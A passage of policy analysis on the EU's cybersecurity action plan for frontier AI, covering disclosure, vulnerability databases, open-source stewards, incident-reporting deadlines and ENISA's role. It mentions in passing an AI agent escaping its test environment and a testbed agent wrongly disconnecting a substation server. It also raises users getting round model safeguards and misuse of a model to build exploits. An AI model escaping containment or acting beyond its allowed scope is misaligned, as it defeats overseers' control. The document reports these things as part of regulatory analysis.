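Keeping the flaw secret until then gives the maker time to write a patch. This works less well if attackers can find the same flaw themselves. ENISA cites a warning from the Dutch cybersecurity centre that the speed of AI agents eliminates the defender's advantage of "private discovery". This supports shorter periods of secrecy, but makers are also receiving more reports than before and may need longer to handle each one. A policy could shorten the period for flaws that common AI tools find easily and keep a longer one for flaws that take unusual skill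 to find.

The Commission does not say what the new policies should contain. It presents the update as part of Member States' existing obligations, but the directive makes disclosure policy part of national cybersecurity strategies, which they need to review only every five years. It would therefore be hard to take a Member State to court for doing nothing until its next review.

Disclosure policies also have to deal with bad reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their disclosure programme because they could not cope with the number of reports and the noise in them. A large bug bounty platform, which pays people for finding flaws, also paused a programme after a surge of AI-assisted reports of mixed quality. A policy could require reporters to prove that a flaw is real. But industry has since told ENISA that AI-assisted reports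 have become much better, so maintainers increasingly receive reports of real flaws, which such a requirement should not filter out.

#### The European Union Vulnerability Database

NIS2 requires ENISA to run a European vulnerability database, the EUVD. It describes known flaws, the products they affect and any available patches, so a company can check whether the products it has installed are affected. In the plan, the European Commission says ENISA should make the database fit for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities and work with Member States to improve its links with national and global databases.

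At that rate, the company that told ENISA it was registering 500 flaws a day would add more than 180,000 entries in a year. ENISA also acknowledges that information about vulnerabilities is often too poor for organisations to act on quickly. For example, a record that omits the affected versions is of little use to a hospital that has to decide within hours whether to switch off a server.

The links to other databases matter because most security tools identify flaws by their numbers in the CVE catalogue. That catalogue depends on American government funding, so the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that promotes open-source software, supports having a European alternative. But in *Keeping Europe safe and advancing Open Source*, the OSI worries that ENISA's system is poorly aligned with CVE and wants the two to work together. If one flaw had two unconnected numbers, a company's scanner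 could count it twice or miss the patch.

#### What to fix first

A manufacturer with hundreds of flaws in its products has to decide which to fix first, and its customers have to decide which patches to install first. The Commission wants clear EU-wide guidance on both decisions, consistent with NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, but does not specify who will write it or when.

ENISA suggests two existing tools. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange is a format in which a maker can state whether a flaw in a component affects its product. A hospital with 300 open flaws might learn that 180 can't be exploited in the products it uses. It could then start with the flaws in its internet-facing systems that attackers are most likely to exploit, ahead of a more severe flaw in an isolated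 laboratory machine.

AI also weakens this approach. ENISA warns that low-risk flaws are no longer harmless because attackers can chain them into a working exploit. One flaw might reveal a username, a second might let an attacker try passwords without limit, and a third might give an ordinary user administrator rights. A list that ranks each flaw separately could put all three near the bottom. Good guidance would therefore have to cover which flaws occur together on the same system.

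#### Writing and installing the patch

The maker can use AI to write the fix, but someone has to check that it works and doesn't create a new flaw. ENISA expects this checking to become a bottleneck. The Commission's main answer is the Grand Challenge on remediation.

In the plan, the Commission calls installing patches the greater challenge. The Cyber Resilience Act helps most with phones, home routers and other devices that can update themselves. It requires manufacturers to supply patches but not to install them on customers' equipment, such as a power company's turbines. NIS2 makes the power company responsible for installing them, and the Commission asks Member States to look for solutions together in the NIS Cooperation Group.

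### Open-source code and its stewards

In the plan, the Commission cites a report by Black Duck, which found open-source code in 98% of the software it examined. In the five industry groups the Commission lists, between 80% and 89% of codebases had at least one high-risk or critical vulnerability. Black Duck sells code-scanning tools, so it has an interest in such findings, and a vulnerability in a codebase is not always exploitable. Still, open-source code is so widely used that one weak library can affect thousands of organisations.

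The Cyber Resilience Act applies to open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially. Volunteers who contribute code to other people's projects have no duties under the Act, and neither does a developer who publishes a free library and accepts donations without seeking a profit. A manufacturer that builds the library into a product must check it carefully and handle its flaws like any others in the product. But if a hospital downloads a free program directly from a volunteer project, there may be no manufacturer to do this.

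The Act creates a third category between manufacturers and volunteers, called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. A typical example is a foundation that hosts and manages a popular project.

Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, as set out in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). They must also cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties. But they don't have to guarantee a support period or supply a patch, and authorities can't fine them. A steward could therefore comply with the Act while a serious flaw stayed open because no volunteer had time to fix it.

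In June 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the Cyber Resilience Act's deadline and unaware of it, according to *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026).

### The Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign

The campaign is the Commission's main proposal for open-source code that critical infrastructure depends on. ENISA will draw up a preliminary list of critical components, using agreed criteria. It will then match projects on the list with sponsors, which could be Member States, EU bodies such as CERT-EU, power companies, manufacturers or other organisations. Sponsors would provide skilled people, AI models or other tools, and work with the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code.

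ENISA will also build a catalogue of AI services that help maintainers repair vulnerabilities. A maintainer who receives 50 reports in a week might use one service to remove duplicates, another to reproduce the flaws and a third to draft patches. The maintainer would still decide what to accept. Member States can also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to scan for vulnerable open-source components in critical infrastructure.

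The Commission promised a first pilot in the last quarter of 2026. ENISA did not appear to have announced the start of the pilot by early December.

*What is Cooking in the EU for Open Source Software?* (jruohonen, 2026) notes that the plan promises no EU funding for open-source projects. Funding could come later, as the Commission wants to use the pilot's results to design an Open Source Maintenance Instrument. The Commission's *Open source strategy* lists this instrument alongside a map of critical dependencies and the ability to keep mirror copies of code.

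### Whether voluntary help is enough

A legal duty to patch would probably not work for volunteers, because someone who maintains a software library in the evenings could stop, leaving users worse off. Maintainers mainly lack time, which sponsors, unlike a law, can provide. Sponsorship also fits the Cyber Resilience Act, under which financial support from manufacturers does not by itself make a free project commercial.

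From December 2027 manufacturers will have a stronger reason to help open-source maintainers. If 300 companies use the same library, each will have to deal with its flaws, and paying one maintainer to fix them at the source would be much cheaper than writing 300 separate patches. The Act will also require manufacturers to report flaws in a component to whoever maintains it. A maintainer could receive many duplicate reports, because the guidance excuses a company from reporting only if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw. A sponsor who sorts incoming reports would be especially useful then.

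However, organisations can benefit from sponsorship without contributing. Suppose 1,000 companies use an open-source library, and a security review would cost €100,000 and save each of them €1,000. The review would save €1 million in total, but no company would gain by paying for it alone. If the campaign persuaded 200 companies to share the cost, each would pay €500 and still save €500 overall. The other 800 would get the same benefit without paying, so some of the 200 might prefer to wait for others to fund the review.

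Legal uncertainty could also deter sponsors. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that the Commission's guidance does not make clear that organisations giving only incidental support are not stewards. A power company that lends an engineer to a project for two months probably isn't a steward, but one that supports it for years might be. The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in the campaign's terms which kinds of support do not make a sponsor a steward.

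Outside help can also be dangerous. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. The person who planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer by offering to help. ENISA would have to vet sponsors and their staff, and maintainers should be free to refuse a sponsor.

The campaign is least suited to abandoned components, because a sponsor needs a maintainer to work with. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers don't have to report flaws in such components to anyone upstream, though they still have to protect their own products. If a hospital uses such a component directly, somebody would have to take over the code, and a company has little reason to do that for free. The Maintenance Instrument could pay for this work if it gets a budget. Until then, the hospital has to replace the component,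 isolate it or hire someone to repair it, because NIS2 makes the hospital responsible for the risk even if nobody maintains the code.

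## Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents

An attack that uses an AI model can lead to reports under four EU laws. Reports from the maker of the attacked product, operators of critical services and banks all eventually reach national incident response teams. The model provider's report goes to the AI Office, and the AI Act does not require the Office to pass it on to those teams or to ENISA.

### One attack and four sets of deadlines

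Suppose a customer of an AI company uses its model to find a flaw in an industrial router and write an exploit for it. The router's maker is based in Denmark. At 09:00 on a Monday, a Belgian electricity operator discovers that someone has taken over the routers in its substations, and 40,000 homes lose power for three hours. At 11:00, an Italian bank finds the same intruder in the routers that connect its branches to its payment system.

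| Who reports, and under which law | Trigger | First report | Second report | Final report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router maker, Cyber Resilience Act | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Exploited flaw: 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Severe incident: one month after the second report | National response team and ENISA, through one platform |
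| Electricity operator, NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | One month after the second report | National response team or authority |
| Bank, DORA | A major IT incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first report | One month after the latest second-stage report | Financial supervisor |
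| Model provider, AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Code: at least every four weeks until resolved | Code: 60 days after the incident is resolved | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns in *CRA reporting obligations* that the deadlines in the first three laws are only superficially similar. They start from different events, so the parties won't necessarily report an attack in the order they noticed it.

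The bank has to report first. An incident is major under DORA if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or passes at least two other thresholds, such as two hours of downtime or 100,000 affected clients. If the bank's staff decide at 15:00 that this incident is major, the first report is due by 19:00 the same day and the second by 19:00 on Thursday. The supervisor then has to share the details with other authorities, including those responsible for NIS2.

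The operator's early warning is due by 09:00 on Tuesday, 14 hours after the bank's deadline, and a fuller notification is due by 09:00 on Thursday. The early warning can be very short, because it mainly has to indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The Belgian response team should give initial feedback within 24 hours if possible, and advice on countermeasures if the operator asks for it.

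The maker's deadlines depend on when it learns that the flaw is being exploited. NIS2 does not expressly require the operator to tell the maker, but an operator with hijacked routers will normally want the maker's help. Suppose the operator's engineers send the maker their logs at 17:00 on Monday. The maker then has reliable evidence of exploitation, so its early warning is due by 17:00 on Tuesday and its second report by 17:00 on Thursday. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it.

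The reporting duty applies even if the maker sold the router in 2019. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its reporting platform confirm that the duty covers all products within the Act's scope, including those already on the market. But the deadline for the final report on an exploited flaw starts only when a fix or workaround becomes available, and the Act does not yet require the maker to produce one. A maker that never fixes an old router may therefore never have to send a final report.

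The model's provider may know nothing about the attack at this point. The operator's logs show what the exploit did, but usually not who or what wrote it. If the Belgian police seize the attacker's laptop ten days later and find the conversations with the model, the provider's deadlines under the Code start when the police tell the provider.

### Whether a customer's misuse is a serious incident

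Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but the definition of that term, in Article 3(49), is about AI systems. It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

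The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and indirect as well as direct causes. The provider would therefore have a weak argument for not reporting on the grounds that its model worked as designed and a criminal caused the harm. Misuse for cyberattacks is also one of the main risks that Article 55 exists to control, and it would be odd if the provider had to assess that risk before release but did not have to report it when it materialised.

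A better defence is that the harm was not great enough. A three-hour blackout is serious but hard to call irreversible. The result would change if the attack destroyed a transformer that takes a year to replace, or if a patient on a home ventilator died. The bank's losses might count as serious harm to property, though the Act doesn't say whether property includes money lost when a service is interrupted.

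Signatories to the Code of Practice have less room for this defence. The Code sets four deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for infringements of fundamental rights obligations

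The second item has no direct equivalent in the Act's definition. A signatory should therefore report the router attack within five days even if the blackout was reversible. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that only the Act's four kinds of harm count. The Commission could answer that the blackout also harmed people's health or property, but it would need evidence from the particular case.

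Reporting depends on the provider finding out that its model was involved. A company that runs its model on its own servers can search its records for the exploit once somebody shows it a copy. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such records, because the attacker runs the model on their own machine. The developer may therefore never find out, in which case the deadlines in the Code never start.

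### Where the information stops

Suppose the AI company's monitoring staff are the first to notice, on the Friday before the attack, that a customer has used its model to build a working exploit for the router. They can close the account, but the customer already has the exploit and no longer needs the model.

The AI Act does not expressly require the company to tell the router's maker. The Cyber Resilience Act puts its reporting duty on the manufacturer of the affected product, not on the AI company. It is also unclear whether the company has a serious incident to report to the AI Office, since nobody has been harmed yet. Warning the maker at this point, three days before the blackout, is therefore voluntary, even though it is the most useful warning in the case.

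A responsible company would probably give that warning anyway. It could write to the manufacturer or to a national response team, which can act as an intermediary. Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report vulnerabilities and threats voluntarily, but ENISA's platform does not accept voluntary reports yet. ENISA tells people who are not manufacturers to contact the national team directly, and warns that the platform may mark their submissions as invalid.

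Even after such a warning, the maker might have nothing to report. The law counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission, so building an exploit is not enough. The warning would still give the maker a weekend to prepare a patch or tell its customers to close remote access.

After the attack, the AI company's report could also stop at the AI Office. Under Article 55, the report goes to the Office and, as appropriate, to the national authorities responsible for the AI Act, which are often not the national response teams. The article does not mention ENISA. The Act's confidentiality rules allow information exchange and warnings, so the Office could forward the report, but it has no deadline for doing so. The report might contain the attacker's prompts and exploits, not yet used, for two other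 routers, which response teams would want within hours.

Information may not flow well from response teams to the AI Office either. According to ENISA, the forms for reporting exploited flaws cover the severity, the malicious actor and the general nature of the exploit. ENISA lists no specific field for the use of AI. A response team could mention it in a free-text field, but the AI Office would not automatically see it.

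In the action plan, the European Commission mentions "secure reporting channels" in support of its supervision of AI providers, and wants ENISA to explore ways to help AI providers share threat intelligence. But it does not propose a procedure for sending serious incident reports from the AI Office to ENISA. The two bodies could agree on one without a new law, for example a rule that any report containing an unpatched vulnerability goes to the response teams the same day, with trade secrets removed.

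### The Single Reporting Platform

The router's maker files all three of its reports through the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA built and runs under Article 16 of the Cyber Resilience Act, so a company that sells a router in 27 countries does not have to notify 27 authorities. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the same platform for open-source software stewards, but their reporting duty starts only on 11 December 2027.

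The maker first has to choose the right national response team, normally the one in the country where it mainly takes decisions about the cybersecurity of its products. The Danish maker therefore chooses the Danish team. A manufacturer with no establishment in the EU goes by the location of its authorised representative or, if it has none, its importer, then its distributor, and finally most of its users. A company that chooses wrongly may have to resubmit the notification.

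ENISA and the Danish team receive the notification at the same time, and the Danish team passes it on to the teams in other countries where the router is available. The notification is particularly valuable in this example because the Belgian and Italian authorities can learn from it that they are dealing with the same flaw.

The Danish team can delay sharing in exceptional circumstances, including at the maker's request. ENISA may then get only partial information until the team releases the rest. One ground for delay is that attackers have exploited the flaw only in the receiving team's own country, which is not the case here. Another is that sharing the details would create an imminent high risk. A maker with no patch might rely on the second ground, since each additional recipient could leak the details. But the delay would leave other operators of the same router without a warning from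 their national teams.

#### The first three months

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA had published the list of national response teams a week earlier and the platform's address only the day before, so companies could not practise on the live system.

Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the platform's first version had no API, so companies had to type each notification into a web form, even if their own software had already collected the data. The first version was also available only in English, and in mid-October ENISA was still considering other languages.

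The platform can also show a report as overdue too early, because it counts 48 hours from the early warning instead of 72 hours from when the maker became aware. If the router's maker learns of the attack at 17:00 on Monday and files its early warning at 18:00, the platform shows the next report as due at 18:00 on Wednesday. The legal deadline is 17:00 on Thursday. ENISA plans to correct this. Until it does, the error most affects the companies that report fastest, but only by sending them unnecessary reminders.

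If the platform is down, manufacturers have to file when it returns. In an emergency, they can contact their national team directly, but they still have to file on the platform afterwards. An outage could be a problem during a large attack, when many manufacturers need the platform at once and attackers may have a reason to disable it.

These are limits of a first version and do not show that the platform has failed. It is harder to judge how well it works in practice, because no public count of notifications was easy to find by early December 2026 and ENISA's first trend report isn't due until September 2028. Without naming any manufacturer, ENISA could publish earlier figures on how many notifications arrive, how many are late and how quickly national teams forward them. Those figures would show whether the platform helps defenders.

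Makers also have a weaker incentive to report until fines apply. The trade news site ComplexDiscovery points out that the Cyber Resilience Act's article on penalties is not among the provisions that apply early. On that reading, authorities cannot fine makers under the Act until 11 December 2027. Until then, a maker that breaks its legal duty to report may risk little more than its reputation.

### Whether AI-found flaws will overwhelm the system

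In the action plan, the European Commission asks ENISA to make the platform fit for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, but does not specify what that requires. The request reflects a common worry that AI will find so many flaws that manufacturers and ENISA cannot process the reports.

For mandatory reports, this worry is misplaced because the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to notify ENISA when attackers exploit a flaw, not when somebody finds one. The company that told ENISA it was registering about 500 flaws a day would not have to report any of them under the Act if nobody was exploiting them. If attackers exploited one in every 1,000, it would have to report a new flaw about every two days. NIS2 and DORA require reports about incidents, so a bank that finds 200 weaknesses in its own systems does not have to report them as incidents.

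The number of mandatory reports could still rise sharply, because AI also makes exploits easier to develop. If attackers exploited one in 20 of the flaws in the example, the company would have to file 25 new notifications a day by hand, each in up to three stages. If the national team had not yet verified the company's representative, the company would reach the platform's limit of 20 notifications on the first day.

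Shared components could also multiply the reports. If attackers exploit a flaw in a library that 300 manufacturers use, the authorities might receive hundreds of notifications about it. ENISA refers companies to the Commission's guidance on whether each manufacturer has to report.

Voluntary reports are likely to cause more trouble, because anyone will be able to submit a flaw that nobody has exploited, and AI tools can produce such reports in very large numbers. ENISA should be able to remove duplicates and check quality before it adds voluntary reporting to the platform. It could also keep these reports in a separate queue, so that a notification about hijacked routers does not wait behind thousands of reports of theoretical flaws.

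Before filing a report, manufacturers have the harder task of working out which of the flaws reported to them attackers are already using. The 24-hour deadline starts when a manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation, so it needs staff who can recognise an urgent message among hundreds. An API would reduce the typing needed to file a report but would not help staff identify exploited flaws.

### The proposed single entry point

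In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify incident reporting. This proposal, which covers data protection, privacy and cybersecurity, is separate from the Digital Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the proposal, organisations would report incidents through one EU website run by ENISA, which would forward each report to the right authorities. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, the website would build on the Single Reporting Platform and begin with a pilot.

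The operator, the bank and the router's maker would then all use the same website, but most of their deadlines would stay the same. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal keeps NIS2's reporting triggers and timetable. The main change is to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. If the attacker had copied customers' personal data, the bank would have to notify the data protection authority only if the breach was likely to create a high risk for those customers, and it would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

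Many Member States don't want ENISA to run such a website. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that they consider it complex and a possible risk to national security. The concern is serious because a single database of attacks on Europe's power grids and banks would be very useful to a hostile state. In a paper circulated through the Council of the EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden proposed that ENISA only run a public website explaining when, where and how to report. Member States alone would still receive the reports directly.

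The Council largely adopted this approach in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Each country would have its own entry point, with an EU-level information point and more harmonised notification rules, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Belgian operator and the Italian bank would report in their own countries. This would help a company that has to notify several authorities in one country, but it would be much less help to a company with incidents in ten countries.

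The outcome is still undecided. White noted in October, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that negotiations could not begin until the Parliament had agreed its own position. CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, opposes an EU-level entry point but observed that the Parliament seemed inclined to keep it.

Neither version appears to cover reports under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the Commission's proposal would affect: NIS2, DORA, the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's laws on critical entities and electronic identification. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asks for the AI Act to be added. If the Parliament and the Council agreed, the AI company could send one report to both the AI Office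 and the response teams. Without that change, it would still report only to the AI Office, and the Danish team might not learn about the attacker's other two exploits until somebody used them.

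## The role and powers of ENISA

ENISA takes part in six of the plan's nine key actions and leads or co-leads three, but it cannot fine companies or tell them what to do. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, made it an adviser and coordinator. The Commission has proposed a stronger mandate and a much larger budget for ENISA, but the budget projection starts in 2028, and four of ENISA's six actions are due by the end of 2026.

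### What the Cybersecurity Act allows

The EU set up ENISA in 2004, and the 2019 Cybersecurity Act made it permanent. Its main office is in Athens. Under the Act, it advises EU institutions and Member States on policy, studies threats and new technologies, and publishes guidance. It also trains national experts and runs exercises such as Cyber Europe.

ENISA supports operational cooperation mainly as the secretariat of two networks. The CSIRTs Network connects the national incident response teams, and EU-CyCLONe connects the authorities that manage large cyber crises. ENISA can also help a country analyse a serious incident if the country asks.

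ENISA's other main task is to draft certification schemes, under which companies can have products tested against common security requirements. The Commission adopts the schemes, and companies can generally choose whether to use them. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the Commission's January proposal to replace the 2019 Act, lists the "stalled implementation" of certification as one of four problems to solve.

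The five laws leave supervision to national authorities, financial supervisors and the AI Office, not to ENISA. If ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 showed that users could easily get round a safeguard, ENISA could warn Anthropic and the AI Office, but only the Commission could require Anthropic to fix the problem.

The Commission cannot add to ENISA's workload just by publishing a Communication. ENISA's Management Board, which has one member from each Member State and two from the Commission, adopts the agency's work programme. If governments think a task in the plan is less urgent than ENISA's existing work, they can give it a low priority.

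### The tasks in the plan and their legal basis

The plan does not cite the Cybersecurity Act as the basis for any of ENISA's tasks. The table shows the provisions that best fit those tasks.

| Task for ENISA | Closest legal basis | Fit with the present mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Help the Commission write the Blueprint | Cybersecurity Act, Article 5: advice on EU policy | Good |
| Build the testing platform and control access to it | Cybersecurity Act, Articles 6 and 9: capacity building and analysis of new technologies | A stretch, since neither article mentions running a test facility for companies |
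| Issue advice on AI-powered threats and on using AI securely | Cybersecurity Act, Article 9: guidance and best practices | Good |
| Prepare the vulnerability database and the Single Reporting Platform for AI | NIS2, Article 12; Cyber Resilience Act, Article 16 | Good |
| Help Member States get patches installed faster | NIS2, Article 14: the NIS Cooperation Group | Good |
| Run the open-source campaign and list AI services for maintainers | Cybersecurity Act, Articles 6 and 9 | A stretch, since matching projects with sponsors goes beyond advice |
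| Support the Grand Challenge | Cybersecurity Act, Article 11: advice on research | Good, if ENISA only advises |
| Help AI providers share threat intelligence | Cybersecurity Act, Articles 6 and 9: support for information sharing | Partial, since ENISA cannot require providers to share anything |
| Add AI skills to the standard job descriptions | Cybersecurity Act, Article 10: education | Good |
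| Join a working group on frontier AI in defence and dual-use systems | None that is clear | The largest stretch, since the Act leaves defence to the Member States |

Actions that stretch ENISA's mandate may still be lawful, since the testing platform and the open-source campaign are voluntary and the Act's articles on capacity building and guidance are broad. Objections are most likely where ENISA makes choices that affect competition. For example, a company that sells an AI tool for repairing code might complain if ENISA's catalogue listed only competing tools. ENISA could defend its choices more easily if it published its selection criteria before choosing which tools to list.

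The European Commission wants a working group of ENISA, the European Defence Agency and Member States to address the risks of using frontier AI in defence and in critical systems with both civilian and military uses. ENISA could safely contribute what it knows about civilian systems, such as how attackers manipulate an AI agent. Advising an army on military networks would be much harder to fit within ENISA's mandate.

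### The testing platform

The platform is for organisations that want to see how an AI tool behaves before they connect it to a live system. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* lists finance, energy, health, transport and public administration as examples of sectors that could benefit.

Participants will be able to run tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of networks and the equipment connected to them. For example, a grid operator might want an AI agent to disconnect infected machines without waiting for staff. Testers infect 50 machines on a simulated network. The agent disconnects 48 of them within four minutes, but it also disconnects a healthy server that controls a substation. On the real network, that mistake might have caused a blackout. The operator now knows that the agent needs human approval before it disconnects any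 control server.

Participants use their own tools and access keys for the models, pay their own costs and are responsible for their methods. ENISA, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), controls access to the platform and combines the results. CERT-EU, Europol, sectoral authorities and Member States will also help.

This arrangement keeps the platform cheap for ENISA but has two weaknesses. Small organisations may be unable to afford a test, and companies and other stakeholders told ENISA that smaller firms need extra help to get access to the latest models. Combined results may also mean little if every participant tests differently. If ten banks tried the same model with ten different sets of tools, ENISA could not tell whether a bad result came from the model or from the bank's set-up. Requiring every participant to run a few standard exercises would make the results much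 easier to compare.

The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges where it can and build new ones only in sectors that have none. It suggests upgrading a platform the JRC already manages. Companies can also offer their own ranges and may receive combined results in return. Using existing infrastructure makes the end-of-2026 deadline more realistic than if ENISA had to start from nothing.

The platform was still under construction on 9 October, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). No announcement that it had opened was easy to find by early December.

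#### Why it is separate from evaluation under the AI Act

Tests on the platform should show whether a model or system is suitable for a particular security task, such as sorting alerts. The European Commission says the platform is not for checking whether models comply with the AI Act. Evaluations that support compliance should show what risks a model creates and how well the provider's safeguards limit them. The Commission argues that the two kinds of testing require different skills and resources.

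The same behaviour can be good in one kind of test and bad in the other. If a model writes a working exploit in ten minutes, a bank's security team can use it to check which of the bank's flaws are dangerous, but an evaluator would record the same ability as a risk. A model that refuses to write any exploit might do very well in the evaluation and be useless to the security team.

Separation probably also makes organisations more willing to take part. A power company might decline if it thought its tests could become evidence in a case against its AI supplier, or reveal its own weaknesses to a supervisor. The shared confidentiality rules should reduce this worry, but the plan does not specify what information ENISA could pass to a regulator.

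### ENISA's guidance on frontier AI

ENISA published *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* on 7 July, the day the Commission presented its plan. ENISA already had an internal draft on 4 May, less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and shared it with the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe four days later. It therefore did not write the guidance to carry out the plan's fourth key action, although it intends to align its recommendations with the plan.

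Citing industry research, ENISA's guidance reports that attackers can start using a newly disclosed flaw within 15 minutes, and that the median time between breaking into a network and taking data out of it has fallen to 72 minutes. It also reports that in 75% of breaches, the victim's logs contained signs of the attack, but these were spread across different tools and nobody acted on them. The 75% figure comes from Palo Alto Networks, which sells tools for detecting attacks and so benefits from such findings.

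ENISA makes recommendations to three groups:

- EU institutions should set common benchmarks for testing how well advanced models can attack systems. ENISA also suggests using European data on incidents and malware to train defensive AI, with strong safeguards, and as a bargaining chip when the EU buys access to models.
- National authorities should scan critical infrastructure for flaws, use AI to look for intruders, and require operators to confirm at annual audits that they meet basic zero-trust standards.
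- Defenders should assume that attackers may already be inside their networks, and aim to detect and respond to an attack in less than ten minutes.

The advice to assume that attackers are inside is partly a response to what ENISA calls "inside-out" attacks. In these, the attacker corrupts a software update or open-source component that the victim trusts, so the victim installs the malicious code. Faster patching does not help when the update itself is corrupted.

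The guidance also warns that if AI causes many serious incidents at once, all of them may meet the legal threshold for reporting, and a national response team may not be able to handle them all. ENISA wants governments to decide in advance which incidents come first and to include private companies in their crisis plans. If a team already knows that it will help hospitals before food producers, it can start work immediately, without a political argument during the crisis.

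ENISA wants people to stay in control, but a person can hardly review every decision if the whole response must take less than ten minutes. A hospital might therefore let software disconnect an office laptop without approval, but require a doctor and an engineer to approve any change to intensive care equipment.

The guidance is more useful as a list of priorities than as a standard that supervisors could apply. It sets no deadlines for installing patches, and a hospital with two IT staff could not come close to meeting the ten-minute target. According to ENISA's legal notice, the guidance is for information only.

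ENISA published another report on AI in November. According to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026), ENISA describes opportunities for both attackers and defenders, and warns that attackers need less time to exploit flaws. It is unclear whether ENISA counts this report towards the plan. By early December, no advice expressly issued by ENISA under the fourth key action was easy to find, although that work was to begin in the third quarter.

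### The division of labour with the AI Office

The AI Office oversees the companies that develop AI models, while ENISA helps defenders deal with the threats those models create. The AI Office can investigate a provider that sells a model with weak safeguards. If criminals use that model to find a flaw in a router, ENISA and the national response teams circulate a warning. The AI Act gives ENISA no power over providers, but it does give the agency a permanent seat on the advisory forum, which advises the Commission and the Member States.

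The boundary is less clear when ENISA tests models itself. It has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, confirmed in October that it was also testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. The JRC is studying Chinese, American and European models on its own secure computers. Stanciuc reports that the JRC's study covers the models' capabilities, limitations and risks, although one official said safety and security were not its main focus.

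These tests could produce evidence that the AI Office needs. For example, if ENISA found that a Chinese open-weight model could break into a simulated hospital network without help, the AI Office could use that result when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. But the plan does not require ENISA to report such findings and sets out no procedure for doing so. It also has no reporting requirement or procedure for incidents on the platform, where an AI agent might escape from a simulated network, as OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July.

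For access to restricted models, ENISA also depends on the goodwill of companies that the Commission regulates. Anthropic can end ENISA's access to Mythos 5, and the terms of access may limit what the agency can share. If ENISA regularly gave the AI Office evidence against Anthropic, the company might be slower to offer the next model. Keeping ENISA out of enforcement reduces this risk, but ENISA could then know about a serious weakness that the AI Office has not found.

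Benchmarks are another area of overlap. ENISA recommends common EU tests of models' offensive abilities, including simulations in which a model combines several flaws into one attack. The AI Office needs similar tests to enforce Article 55, and the EU evaluation capacity will need them too. The European Commission says the capacity will contribute to the Office's regulatory work but does not describe a role for ENISA in it. If each body developed its own tests, a provider could get three different scores for the same model.

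The JRC is building the platform with ENISA and also does research for the AI Office on how to classify models, so it could help connect the two. A written agreement between ENISA and the AI Office would be more reliable. It could specify which test results ENISA passes on, how quickly, and what it must keep confidential. It could also provide for the AI Office to forward serious incident reports to ENISA.

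### The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2

The Commission's proposal of 20 January 2026, COM(2026) 11, would replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The Commission says ENISA's mandate should change because later laws have repeatedly added tasks without a full review of the agency's core responsibilities and resources, and that this has "created inefficiencies and insufficient prioritisation of core tasks". The Commission gave ENISA further tasks in the July 2026 action plan.

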